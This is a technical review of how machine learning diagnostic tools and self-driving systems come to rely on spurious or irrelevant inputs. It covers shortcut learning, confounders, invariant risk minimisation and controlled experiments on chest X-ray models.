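# Robustness of machine learning diagnostic and driving systems to spurious or irrelevant inputs

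## What spurious and irrelevant inputs are, and how they reach a decision

Machine learning systems read X-rays in hospitals, suggest diagnoses from lists of symptoms, and steer cars on public roads. Engineers train these systems on many examples instead of writing a rule for each decision. Most of the examples come with the right diagnosis or a human driver's action, and engineers adjust the model until its outputs match. Anything in the examples can come to influence the output, including the lettering in the corner of an X-ray as well as the lung, or a building beside the road as well as the car ahead. A system is robust to spurious or irrelevant inputs if its decision stays the same when those inputs appear, disappear or change, but still changes when something relevant does.

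### How a diagnostic model gets to an answer

An image classifier turns a picture into a score. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for JF CXR-1, a tuberculosis detector that China's regulator approved as a medical device in 2022. The software first raises the X-ray's contrast, crops it to 1024 by 1024 pixels and centres the pixel values. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces feature maps, which are grids that record where certain patterns occur. The network reduces these to a single number between 0 and 1, and the manufacturer's manual calls for further tuberculosis tests if that number exceeds 0.35. No step separates the lungs from the rest of the image, so a metal marker goes through the same calculations as a lesion, and only training determines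 how much weight the marker gets.

A symptom-based predictor starts from how common each disease is and revises that figure as findings come in. One standard method, naive Bayes, uses the rule

P(D | S) = P(D) × P(S | D) / P(S),

where D is the disease and S the symptom. The fraction P(S | D) / P(S) works as an adjustment factor, as *Enhancing ontology-driven diagnostic reasoning with a symptom-dependency-aware Naïve Bayes classifier* explains: above 1 it raises the probability of the disease, below 1 it lowers it, and at exactly 1 it changes nothing. If one in ten heart attack patients once sprained an ankle, and so did one in ten people generally, the factor is 1 and the sprain drops out.

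Symptom checkers run this kind of loop as a dialogue. *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* (Löwe and Löwe, 2026) tests a veterinary one on about 550 diseases each for dogs and cats. The checker asks about the symptom that currently has the highest score, then multiplies each disease's score by a factor that depends on the answer and on how strongly experts link the symptom to the disease. An answer of "don't know" leaves the disease scores unchanged. Experts supplied these links by hand, but a model that learns them from data can form one from correlation alone. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) object in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that such models identify diseases that are correlated with the symptoms, while a doctor wants the disease that causes them.

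A large language model receives the whole case as running text. It splits the text into fragments, calculates how strongly each fragment should affect the processing of the others, and generates an answer piece by piece. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* that these weights come from training and follow no clinical order of importance. They added a *distractor*, an irrelevant statement, to a case about a drowsy man with slurred speech and a smell of alcohol. In the added sentence, the man's aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and cited the candy as a reason.

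### How a driving system gets to an action

The classical design is a pipeline, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes each of its modules. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software finds and classifies objects and estimates where they are and how fast they move. Prediction software forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a path for the car, and control software converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it. If perception software reports a shadow as a stationary object, the planning software makes the car brake, which would be correct if the object were real.

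The newer design trains every step from sensor data to planned path together. Engineers call it end-to-end, a term that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as overloaded. Early versions went straight from camera image to steering angle. Many current ones still contain recognisable parts, such as object lists or maps, but count as end-to-end because training tunes all of them for the final driving. Tesla's driver assistance system uses eight cameras and a neural network that, according to Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard for European regulators, learns to imitate good human driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other representations, another generates a path from them, and a separate onboard layer checks the path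 before the car follows it.

The design matters a good deal for tracing errors. In a pipeline, an engineer can check whether the perception stage had already listed the phantom object. But if a network goes directly from pixels to path, a building façade can slow the car without appearing anywhere as an object.

### The terms

An *irrelevant input* carries no information about the right decision once the relevant inputs are known. If Y is the right decision, R the relevant inputs and I the irrelevant one, then P(Y | R, I) = P(Y | R). An ankle sprain from ten years ago is irrelevant to diagnosing a man's chest pain. Umbrellas on the pavement are a less obvious example for a driving system. They suggest that the road is slippery, but they add no information about grip once the car has measured the grip itself.

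A *spurious input* misleads a system, either because it appears to show something that is not there or because it correlated with the right answer in the training data for no lasting reason. On a chest X-ray, for example, the shadow of a nipple can look like a nodule. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving planner that slows near a particular façade because human drivers in the training logs often happened to slow there.

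A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model builds on a spurious input and that works only while the training correlation holds. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout but could only guess once the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures favours shape, the rule people had in mind. A medical example of a shortcut is inferring pneumonia from a hospital's marker on an X-ray film.

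In driving, this problem is called *causal confusion*. A model that copies human drivers attributes their actions to things that merely accompanied them. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the standard example of a model that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the training data very well but is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the car brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard has less information but can't make this mistake. More information can therefore make an imitating model worse, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found. Speed readings can cause the same problem, because a model that receives them may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026)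 still lists such errors as a persistent hazard of imitation learning.

Many shortcuts arise from a *confounder*, a factor that influences both an input and the outcome and so creates a correlation between them. A hospital is a confounder if it admits the sickest patients and puts its own marker on every X-ray, because the marker then correlates with pneumonia. In driving, rain is a confounder because it leads people to carry umbrellas and drivers to slow down. Much of the machine learning literature uses "confounder" loosely for the misleading feature itself, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends reserving the word for the common cause.

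A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The usual medical example is a move to a hospital with different scanners and patients. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates a severe case, in which a correlation is positive in training and negative at test, so a model relying on it alone would do worse than chance. Driving models can also cause a shift through their own errors. Guan and colleagues note that a small steering error takes a model trained to imitate human drivers to a spot on the road that those drivers seldom occupied in the training data, and that errors then compound.

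Researchers detect these effects mainly with the *perturbation test*, which changes only an irrelevant part of the input and measures how often or how far the output moves. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested models that read both images and text. They added up to five unrelated earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan, to a chest X-ray case and counted the correct answers that became wrong. In driving, Guo and colleagues delete one object at a time from a planner's internal list and measure the distance between the paths planned with and without it. A large distance alone doesn't show that the object was irrelevant, since deleting the car in front should change the plan, so they separately calculate from positions and speeds whether the object could physically have affected the self-driving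 car.

### A sprain, a shadow and a hospital marker

Discussions of robustness often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

When a chest pain history includes an old ankle sprain, every input is correct, so if the sprain changes the diagnosis, the fault lies entirely in how the model weighs its inputs. Removing ankle injuries from all chest pain histories would sometimes discard relevant information. A sprain three weeks ago that put the leg in a cast, for example, raises the risk of a blood clot in the lung, which causes chest pain. A fact's relevance depends on its context, so no fixed list of topics to ignore will separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones.

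With the shadow, the error occurs before the planner makes a decision. A planner that receives a report of a stationary object thirty metres ahead in its lane should brake, and making it less responsive to such reports would make it dangerous. The repair belongs in the sensor, in perception, or in a cross-check against a second sensor. Medical imaging systems make similar errors. When a radiologist re-reviewed an AI tool's mistakes for *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, common causes of false alarms included the shadows of nipples, breasts and shoulder blades, and blood vessels seen end-on. *Navigating the Spectrum* also reports false alarms from catheter material and port needles, which radiologists seldom mistake for nodules.

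In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined how well pneumonia detectors generalize across three hospital systems. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The marker correctly identifies the hospital and improves predictions on films from the same hospitals, so removing it may lower the measured accuracy.

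That makes the marker the hardest of the three to catch. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the data developers usually set aside for testing often contains the same correlation, so the score stays high. It also helps to ask where a correlation came from. Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches anywhere in the world, but a marker predicts pneumonia only because films from particular sources were pooled, and collecting the data differently could break the link.

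### Two ways to be wrong

A diagnostic or driving system can err by reacting to an irrelevant input or by ignoring a relevant one. In diagnosis, the first error means needless tests and the second a missed disease. In driving, the first means needless braking and the second a collision. These harms are rarely equal, and decision theory deals with how to weigh them. But a remedy that reduces one error by increasing the other is not obviously an improvement.

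Jiang and colleagues ran the tuberculosis detector on X-rays from 93,319 patients, 273 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. It flagged 13,515 people and caught 229 of the 273. The radiologists who had originally read the X-rays suspected tuberculosis in 679 people and caught 70. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the people the software flagged had confirmed tuberculosis, although some of the others may have had infections that the laboratory missed. Raising the cut-off from 0.35 to 0.75 would have reduced the flags to 4,618 but missed 40 more confirmed cases, and it would not have made the model rely on the right part of the X-ray.

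Both errors also occur in cars. In June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas, and in March it had closed another into collisions in poor visibility (NHTSA, 2026).

A model that gives every patient the same diagnosis passes any perturbation test. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, showed a milder form of this problem in a study by Restrepo and colleagues. Unrelated reports turned fewer than 3% of its correct answers into wrong ones. But when the researchers kept the text of each case and swapped its X-ray for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. When they kept the X-ray and swapped the text instead, accuracy fell to 0.18. GPT-5 was answering from the text and hardly using the image. A perturbation test should therefore be paired with a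 test that changes a relevant input and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

Nearly all the inputs discussed here are incidental. Nobody put the shadow on the road or the token on the film to deceive. People can also fool sensors and models deliberately. A successful deception is relevant because it shows that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary traffic or patients would expose that weakness.

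### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish when a training method will favour a shortcut, and under what assumptions a model could do without one, but not whether the product a hospital has bought relies on one. Controlled experiments come closer, because changing one input while holding everything else fixed shows how that input affects the output. However, they test only the inputs that somebody thought to vary, and the results depend on the measure used. *Mask of Truth* covered up parts of medical images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-ray models. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures showed no sign of shortcuts, but the models could still have been using them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of 173 papers by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, concluded that most machine learning studies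 in the field neither report nor test for shortcuts, so readers can't assume a model is free of them because its paper doesn't mention any.

Trials of remedies measure whether a method makes a model depend less on a shortcut the researchers already know about. They reveal much less about shortcuts nobody has identified. Records of cars and diagnostic tools in use cover real roads and real patients, which laboratory tests lack. But a driver's complaint about sudden braking seldom establishes what the software reacted to, and a missed tumour is recorded only if someone finds it later.

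A mathematical proof of robustness covers every input within a stated range, but that range is usually far narrower than what a system encounters on the road or in a clinic. Test drives and clinical trials sample real conditions and can establish an upper limit on the failure rate, but the amount of testing needed rises steeply as that limit gets lower. Regulations and technical standards show what a manufacturer must demonstrate before selling a system, not how the system behaves afterward.

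## Theory: why learned systems use irrelevant inputs, and when they can ignore them

With Y for the right decision, X for the relevant inputs and S for an irrelevant one, the definition of irrelevance given earlier reads

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X),

Statisticians call this conditional independence. The equation describes patients or traffic, and a model trained on them need not obey it.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training examples. Under ideal conditions, this would produce a model that does not need S, because the best possible prediction from X and S, P(Y | X, S), equals P(Y | X) when S is irrelevant. Those conditions are unlimited data, complete measurement of X, examples in which X and S vary separately, and a training procedure that finds the most accurate model. Developers of diagnostic and driving systems can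 rarely count on any of these.

### Chance patterns in small samples

Suppose dry skin occurs in 30% of patients with disease A and 30% of patients with disease B. Its likelihood ratio (the rate in A divided by the rate in B) is 1, so it should not affect the choice between them. A developer collects 50 patients with each disease, and by chance 18 of the A patients and 12 of the B patients have dry skin. The estimated rates are then 36% and 24%, and their ratio is 1.5. If the two diseases were equally likely beforehand, dry skin now moves a patient's odds of having A rather than B from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which raises the probability of A from 50% to 60%.

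If the patient has three such symptoms, a naive Bayes model treats them as independent and multiplies their ratios. The odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 1, so the model assigns the diagnosis a probability of 77%, even though none of the symptoms has any bearing on it.

Ordinary chance is enough to produce this. With 50 patients per disease, about 23% of irrelevant symptoms this common will show a gap of six or more patients either way, so a questionnaire with 100 such symptoms would contain about two dozen misleading ones. Some would favour A and others B, so they partly cancel in a patient who has many, but a patient with only three may well have three that favour the same disease. Multiplying can also add an error. If the three symptoms always occur together because one allergy causes them all, they are one piece of evidence, and even the unlucky sample supports a probability of only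 60%.

More data helps, but slowly. With 50 patients per disease, the estimated ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.36, and with 5,000 by about 1.03. Nobody has 5,000 patients with a rare disease, so developers also use regularisation, a penalty that pulls every estimated effect towards zero unless the data strongly support it.

### A common cause

A confounder makes S predictive however much data there is. The smallest causal graph of this kind, with arrows running from causes to effects, is

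S ← Z → Y.

Let Z be rain, S umbrellas on the pavement, and Y a human driver slowing down. Suppose it rains in 20% of the training scenes, umbrellas appear in 90% of rainy scenes and 10% of dry ones, and drivers slow in 80% of rainy scenes and 10% of dry ones, whether or not umbrellas are present. Drivers then slow in 58% of the scenes with umbrellas and 12% of those without, although no arrow runs from S to Y.

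Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, try to remove such correlations from a driving model with a formula from causal inference, the backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The expression do(S = s) means that someone sets S to s instead of merely observing it. The formula takes the probability in rainy and dry scenes separately, then averages the two, weighted by how common each kind of scene is overall. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% with or without umbrellas.

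The adjustment requires knowing what Z is. In real driving data the confounders are numerous and unrecorded, so Tang and colleagues substitute a dictionary of typical contexts, made by clustering the internal features of an already trained driving model. The adjustment can be no better than this dictionary. The adjustment also needs examples of every combination. If one hospital puts its marker on every film and no other hospital uses that marker, there are no unmarked films from the first hospital to compare with its marked ones.

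Umbrellas are irrelevant only if the model also receives the wetness of the road. If wetness can't be determined from the camera image, umbrellas carry information about it, and the most accurate model for those data has to use them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because accuracy on the training distribution conflicts with sound behaviour elsewhere. Its medical example is the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions. The ink may reflect things that a doctor knew and the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier gains accuracy by using it. That information is missing when the classifier is used before a doctor has examined the lesion.

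One confounder can cause both unnecessary and delayed reactions. In an example from Tang and colleagues, other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections. A planner may then learn to slow down because it is at an intersection rather than because another car is braking, so it brakes at empty intersections and reacts sluggishly when a car brakes somewhere else.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) works out exactly when a model with two yes-or-no inputs, one stable and one a shortcut, will rely on the shortcut. If the stable input is imperfect, a model trained with regularisation follows the shortcut as soon as the shortcut is the more reliable input in training. In one of Li's settings, the stable input is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%, so the model follows the shortcut. The model still beats the stable rule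 when it is used somewhere the shortcut is right 85% of the time, and a developer who tests only there will see no problem. But where the correlation has reversed and the shortcut is right 35% of the time, the model does worse than chance.

### Why training can favour the shortcut

Li also proves that if the stable input is perfect, the shortcut gains some weight but never enough to change an answer. This result assumes that the stable input is as easy to learn as the shortcut, but a subtle lesion is harder to learn.

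In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a case where the true signal is harder to learn. The right answer depends on whether two inputs agree or differ, so neither is informative alone. A third input matches the answer in nearly all training examples. The first two inputs fully determine the answer, and the network can represent this rule.

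The network still learns the shortcut. Its weight on the third input grows exponentially at the start of training, because that input is useful on its own. Soon the network classifies nearly all the examples correctly and by a wide margin. Training adjusts weights in proportion to the remaining error, so little error is left to drive learning of the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on those where it gives the wrong label. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof covers an extreme correlation, in which the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but without forgetting the shortcut.

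Regularisation, which protects against chance patterns, can also increase reliance on a correlated input. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression where the answer depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a picture, and the background is irrelevant once the boat is known. With ample data, a model trained without a penalty learns essentially no dependence on the background, but one trained with a penalty does depend on it. This is because the usual penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smaller for two medium weights than for one large one. For example, if two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the correct weights are 1 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights moves the best solution to 0.725 and 0.225, even with unlimited data.

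Developers usually choose the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, in their setting, this strength always falls in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the background. Tuning for accuracy therefore causes some of that reliance.

### Equal scores, different models

When X and S nearly always agree in the training data, rules based on X, S or both score about the same. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which model a developer gets.

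Their clearest example comes from genetics. Many genetic variants are statistically near-duplicates, so a risk score can include any one variant from a cluster. The researchers built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure that differed only in which variant they used from each cluster. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. Their performance varied much more on the other participants, and the scores' ranks in the two groups correlated only weakly (0.135).

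Image models behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten detectors of diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. The detectors' AUROC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test had fewer images, but that would not explain all of the extra variation. They repeated the procedure with ten classifiers of skin conditions and found weaker evidence. Accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied more between models than chance would easily produce, but the variation for a lighter type was consistent with noise.

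These two imaging tests show that the models process unfamiliar images differently, but not which features each model uses. They also show that training several models and picking the one with the best test score does not select for insensitivity to any input, because their scores are too similar to distinguish them. Underspecification is still a less serious problem than a structural conflict, because if a model that ignores S is already among the equally accurate ones, a developer can choose it without losing accuracy. Training several copies and comparing them on a changed input gives a rough indication of which problem a developer has, since a structural conflict makes all copies fail alike.

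### Invariance to a named factor

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea behind the perturbation test into a definition. Let W(s) be the whole input, such as an image or a case history, as it would have been if the factor S had taken the value s and everything not caused by S had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to S if

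f(W(s)) = f(W(s′)) for all values s and s′.

Developers need to know whether they can obtain an invariant model that still predicts well. They usually can't test invariance directly, for instance by X-raying the same patient at the same moment in two hospitals. But Veitch and colleagues show that invariance produces a pattern in ordinary data, which depends on the causal structure. They illustrate this result with product and film reviews, and the examples in the table apply it to diagnosis and driving.

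| Causal structure | Example | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer causes the input | Pneumonia changes the X-ray, and hospitals differ in how common it is | Among patients with pneumonia, scores have the same distribution at every hospital; likewise among patients without it |
| The input causes the answer, and a confounder links S to the answer | The scene makes a driver brake; one city has both cautious drivers and distinctive street lamps | Outputs have the same overall distribution with and without those lamps |
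| The input causes the answer, and selective data collection links S to the answer | An archive keeps clips only if the driver braked or the road had a tunnel | Among clips with braking, outputs have the same distribution with and without a tunnel; likewise among clips without braking |

The last row also requires that S carry no other information about the answer. If confounding and selection both occur in the causal direction, the theorem gives no test.

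Choosing the wrong row can make a model worse. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, a correct detector should give higher scores there on average. Forcing the overall score distributions to match would push it to miss cases at that hospital or report false ones at the other. On review data where the answer caused the text, Veitch and colleagues found that the mismatched penalty made a model more sensitive to the factor it was supposed to ignore. Choosing the right row therefore requires knowing the direction of causation, which differs between the report's two fields. A disease usually causes the image, whereas a driving scene causes the driver's action. Müller and Berens also draw the medical graph from disease to image, with the confounding attribute as a second cause of the X-ray.

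Passing the test doesn't prove invariance. The test compares distributions, so it would not detect a marker that raised some patients' scores and lowered others' but left the overall distribution unchanged. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of observational data. Ruling out such effects requires pairs of inputs that differ only in S.

Under the first structure in the table, the best invariant model for the training data is also the best invariant model in any new setting where only the spurious link between S and the answer has changed. For the city with cautious drivers, this guarantee holds only if their caution simply adds to the effect of the scene. If it changes how they respond to pedestrians, the relation to be learned differs from city to city. The guarantee also requires each answer to be as common in the new setting as in the training data. Disease rates usually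 differ between hospitals, so even an invariant detector may need recalibration when it is moved to a new one.

Invariance can also remove useful information. In the earlier example, an ankle sprain put a leg in a cast, which raised the risk of a clot in the lung. Without the sprain there would be no cast, so a model that is fully invariant to the sprain must also ignore the cast. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that an invariant model discards whatever S influences, even when that information is useful everywhere. Requiring equal outputs with and without umbrellas causes a related problem. Rain affects both the umbrellas and the visible road, so this requirement would also penalise a sensible response to rain.

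### Learning from several environments

Even if nobody can name S, a developer may still know where each example came from, such as which hospital or city. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose using these sources, which they call environments. They reason that a relation is probably spurious if it differs between environments and worth learning if it stays the same.

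Their worked example has the same structure as the dashboard light that comes on when a driver brakes. An input X₁ causes the answer Y, and Y causes a second input X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

Ordinary regression on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one environment, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and if it is 20 in another, they are 0.05 and 0.95. Both solutions rely almost entirely on X₂, which is a consequence of the answer. Regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in every environment, which distinguishes it from regression on both inputs.

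Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) generalises this. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns them into an answer. With R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e.

So the features must be ones for which the same classifier is best in every environment. This constraint is hard to impose directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training error, equal to the squared gradient of each environment's error with respect to a scaling factor on the output. The penalty is above zero if scaling the output up or down would reduce the error at one hospital.

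For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all valid environments if there are enough training environments and they differ enough. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, r independent features), the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments. If each hospital is one environment, 100 inputs and 10 features would require more than 100 hospitals. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments, because they follow the same distribution. Two environments were often enough in the researchers' experiments, but they could not prove a nonlinear version of the theorem.

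*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when IRM fails. It assumes unlimited data from E environments and d_e features whose relation to the answer varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal model if E is greater than d_e. Otherwise its best solution relies on the varying features. Roughly, each environment imposes one condition on how the varying features may be combined, and if there are at least as many of these features as environments, some combination satisfies every condition. A model that uses this combination looks stable in every training environment and has a lower training error than the ideal model, but it fails elsewhere. An X-ray has many features that could vary between hospitals, and few datasets cover more than a handful of hospitals.

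The result is worse in the nonlinear case, where Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no IRM penalty. In an environment far enough from the training ones, this model behaves like one from ordinary training, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it gets almost every case wrong. They extend the result to several successors of IRM. Their proof shows that a bad model can satisfy the objective, but not that training will usually find one.

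Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, shift attention from the number of environments to how much they differ. In their linear model the spurious inputs follow the answer with a strength that can vary by environment. If the strength is the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the stable inputs. If it varies, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

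k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of stable ones, and γ the size of the difference between environments. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. Two hospitals with opposite habits can therefore teach a model more than ten that follow the same protocol. The differences must also cover every spurious direction. The general condition for this requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which is the same count that Rosenfeld and colleagues arrived at, although fewer can do if the spurious inputs vary in a simple pattern.

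Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which the data are sufficient to identify the stable input by exhaustive search, but no fast algorithm can find it, assuming a certain search problem is as hard as they suppose. This is a worst case. They also list conditions under which fast methods work, such as when each spurious input's correlation with the answer visibly changes between environments, which a developer can check before training.

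### When reacting is the right policy

So far S has been something a perfect model would ignore. A faint or doubtful sensor reading is different, because it may be real. Let p be the probability that the object ahead exists, C_false the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of not braking for a real obstacle. Assume for simplicity that braking prevents the collision. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when p exceeds

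p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose a certain kind of shadowy reading turns out to be a real obstacle once in 500 times. Over 500 such readings, always braking causes 499 false stops, while never braking causes one miss, which is as bad as 1,000 false stops. The best policy is therefore to brake every time, even though 499 of the 500 stops are false. Because a sensible policy under uncertainty produces some false stops, their existence alone doesn't show that a car has learned a shortcut.

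The same reasoning applies to a medical cut-off. In the tuberculosis detector that Jiang and colleagues studied, the lower cut-off caught 40 more confirmed cases than the higher one but also flagged 8,857 other people. If none of them had tuberculosis, the lower cut-off is better only if missing one case is worse than about 221 needless follow-ups.

Even with a low threshold, a system should not react to an irrelevant input. Such an input has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave p unchanged, however harmful the possible errors are. A low threshold makes shortcuts more dangerous. If the true probability of an obstacle is 0.02% and a learned association with a building façade multiplies the system's estimate by ten, a car with a braking threshold between 0.02% and 0.2% will brake unnecessarily.

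Better evidence reduces false stops without that trade-off. For example, a second sensor might detect 99% of real obstacles, rarely report one that isn't there, and fail independently of the first. If it detects nothing, the probability of a real obstacle falls from 0.2% to about 0.002%, and the car can safely drive on. Raising the braking threshold instead would also suppress reactions to real obstacles.

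### What has to come from outside the data

Suppose a training table has two columns that each match the diagnosis in 90% of cases, and swapping them leaves all the statistics unchanged. One column records a shadow in the lung and the other a hospital marker. An algorithm that receives only the numbers has no basis for preferring the shadow, even with more rows of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues proved a formal version of this, an impossibility result for environments that all share the same spurious correlation.

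Each method that avoids the problem relies on outside knowledge. The method of Veitch and colleagues requires someone to specify the irrelevant factor and the direction of causation. IRM requires environment labels and the assumption that whatever is stable across environments is also what matters. The backdoor adjustment requires measurements of the confounder or a good proxy for it.

The simplest way to make a model ignore an input completely is to delete it, as when a dashboard light is left out of a driving model's input. That too requires knowing what to delete, and it fails when other inputs carry the same information. Müller and Berens, for example, train models to predict both a lung condition and the patient's sex from the same X-ray, so removing sex from the patient's record would not hide it from the model. Formal verification can prove that a trained network's output stays the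 same under certain changes to its input, but an engineer must first specify which changes should not matter.

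## Controlled experiments on medical images

In a controlled experiment, researchers can vary a lung shadow and a hospital marker independently, even if the two appear together in the training data. Since about 2018, researchers have run such experiments on X-rays, skin photographs, MRI scans and tissue slides. Some show only that a shortcut was available in the images, while others show that a particular model used it. Whether the model would harm patients also depends on where a hospital uses it and what doctors do with its output.

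Most of the results below are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Testing at another hospital

In the most common design, researchers train a model on images from some hospitals and test it on images from another. Zech and colleagues did this in 2018 with 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

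That gap could have more than one cause, since hospitals differ in their patients and the criteria for labeling pneumonia were looser at Mount Sinai than elsewhere. So the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on films from those two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on films from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Since the training sets differed only in how well the hospital predicted pneumonia, this is good evidence that the model used the hospital's identity. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

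A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. In NIH films divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the metal token in the corner would not have fixed the problem.

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even more obvious flaw. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positives from negatives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built their dataset the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), with 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.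 Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive X-ray did not help. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that a new network design had limited impact, while changing the data had a sizable one. In later work on other chest conditions, Rafferty and Rajan compared network designs across four large X-ray archives and found none that was consistently robust to a change of archive.

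Testing a model on data from other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals too. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both the training hospital and the new one, the score of a model that relies on sex will not drop. The researchers therefore concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

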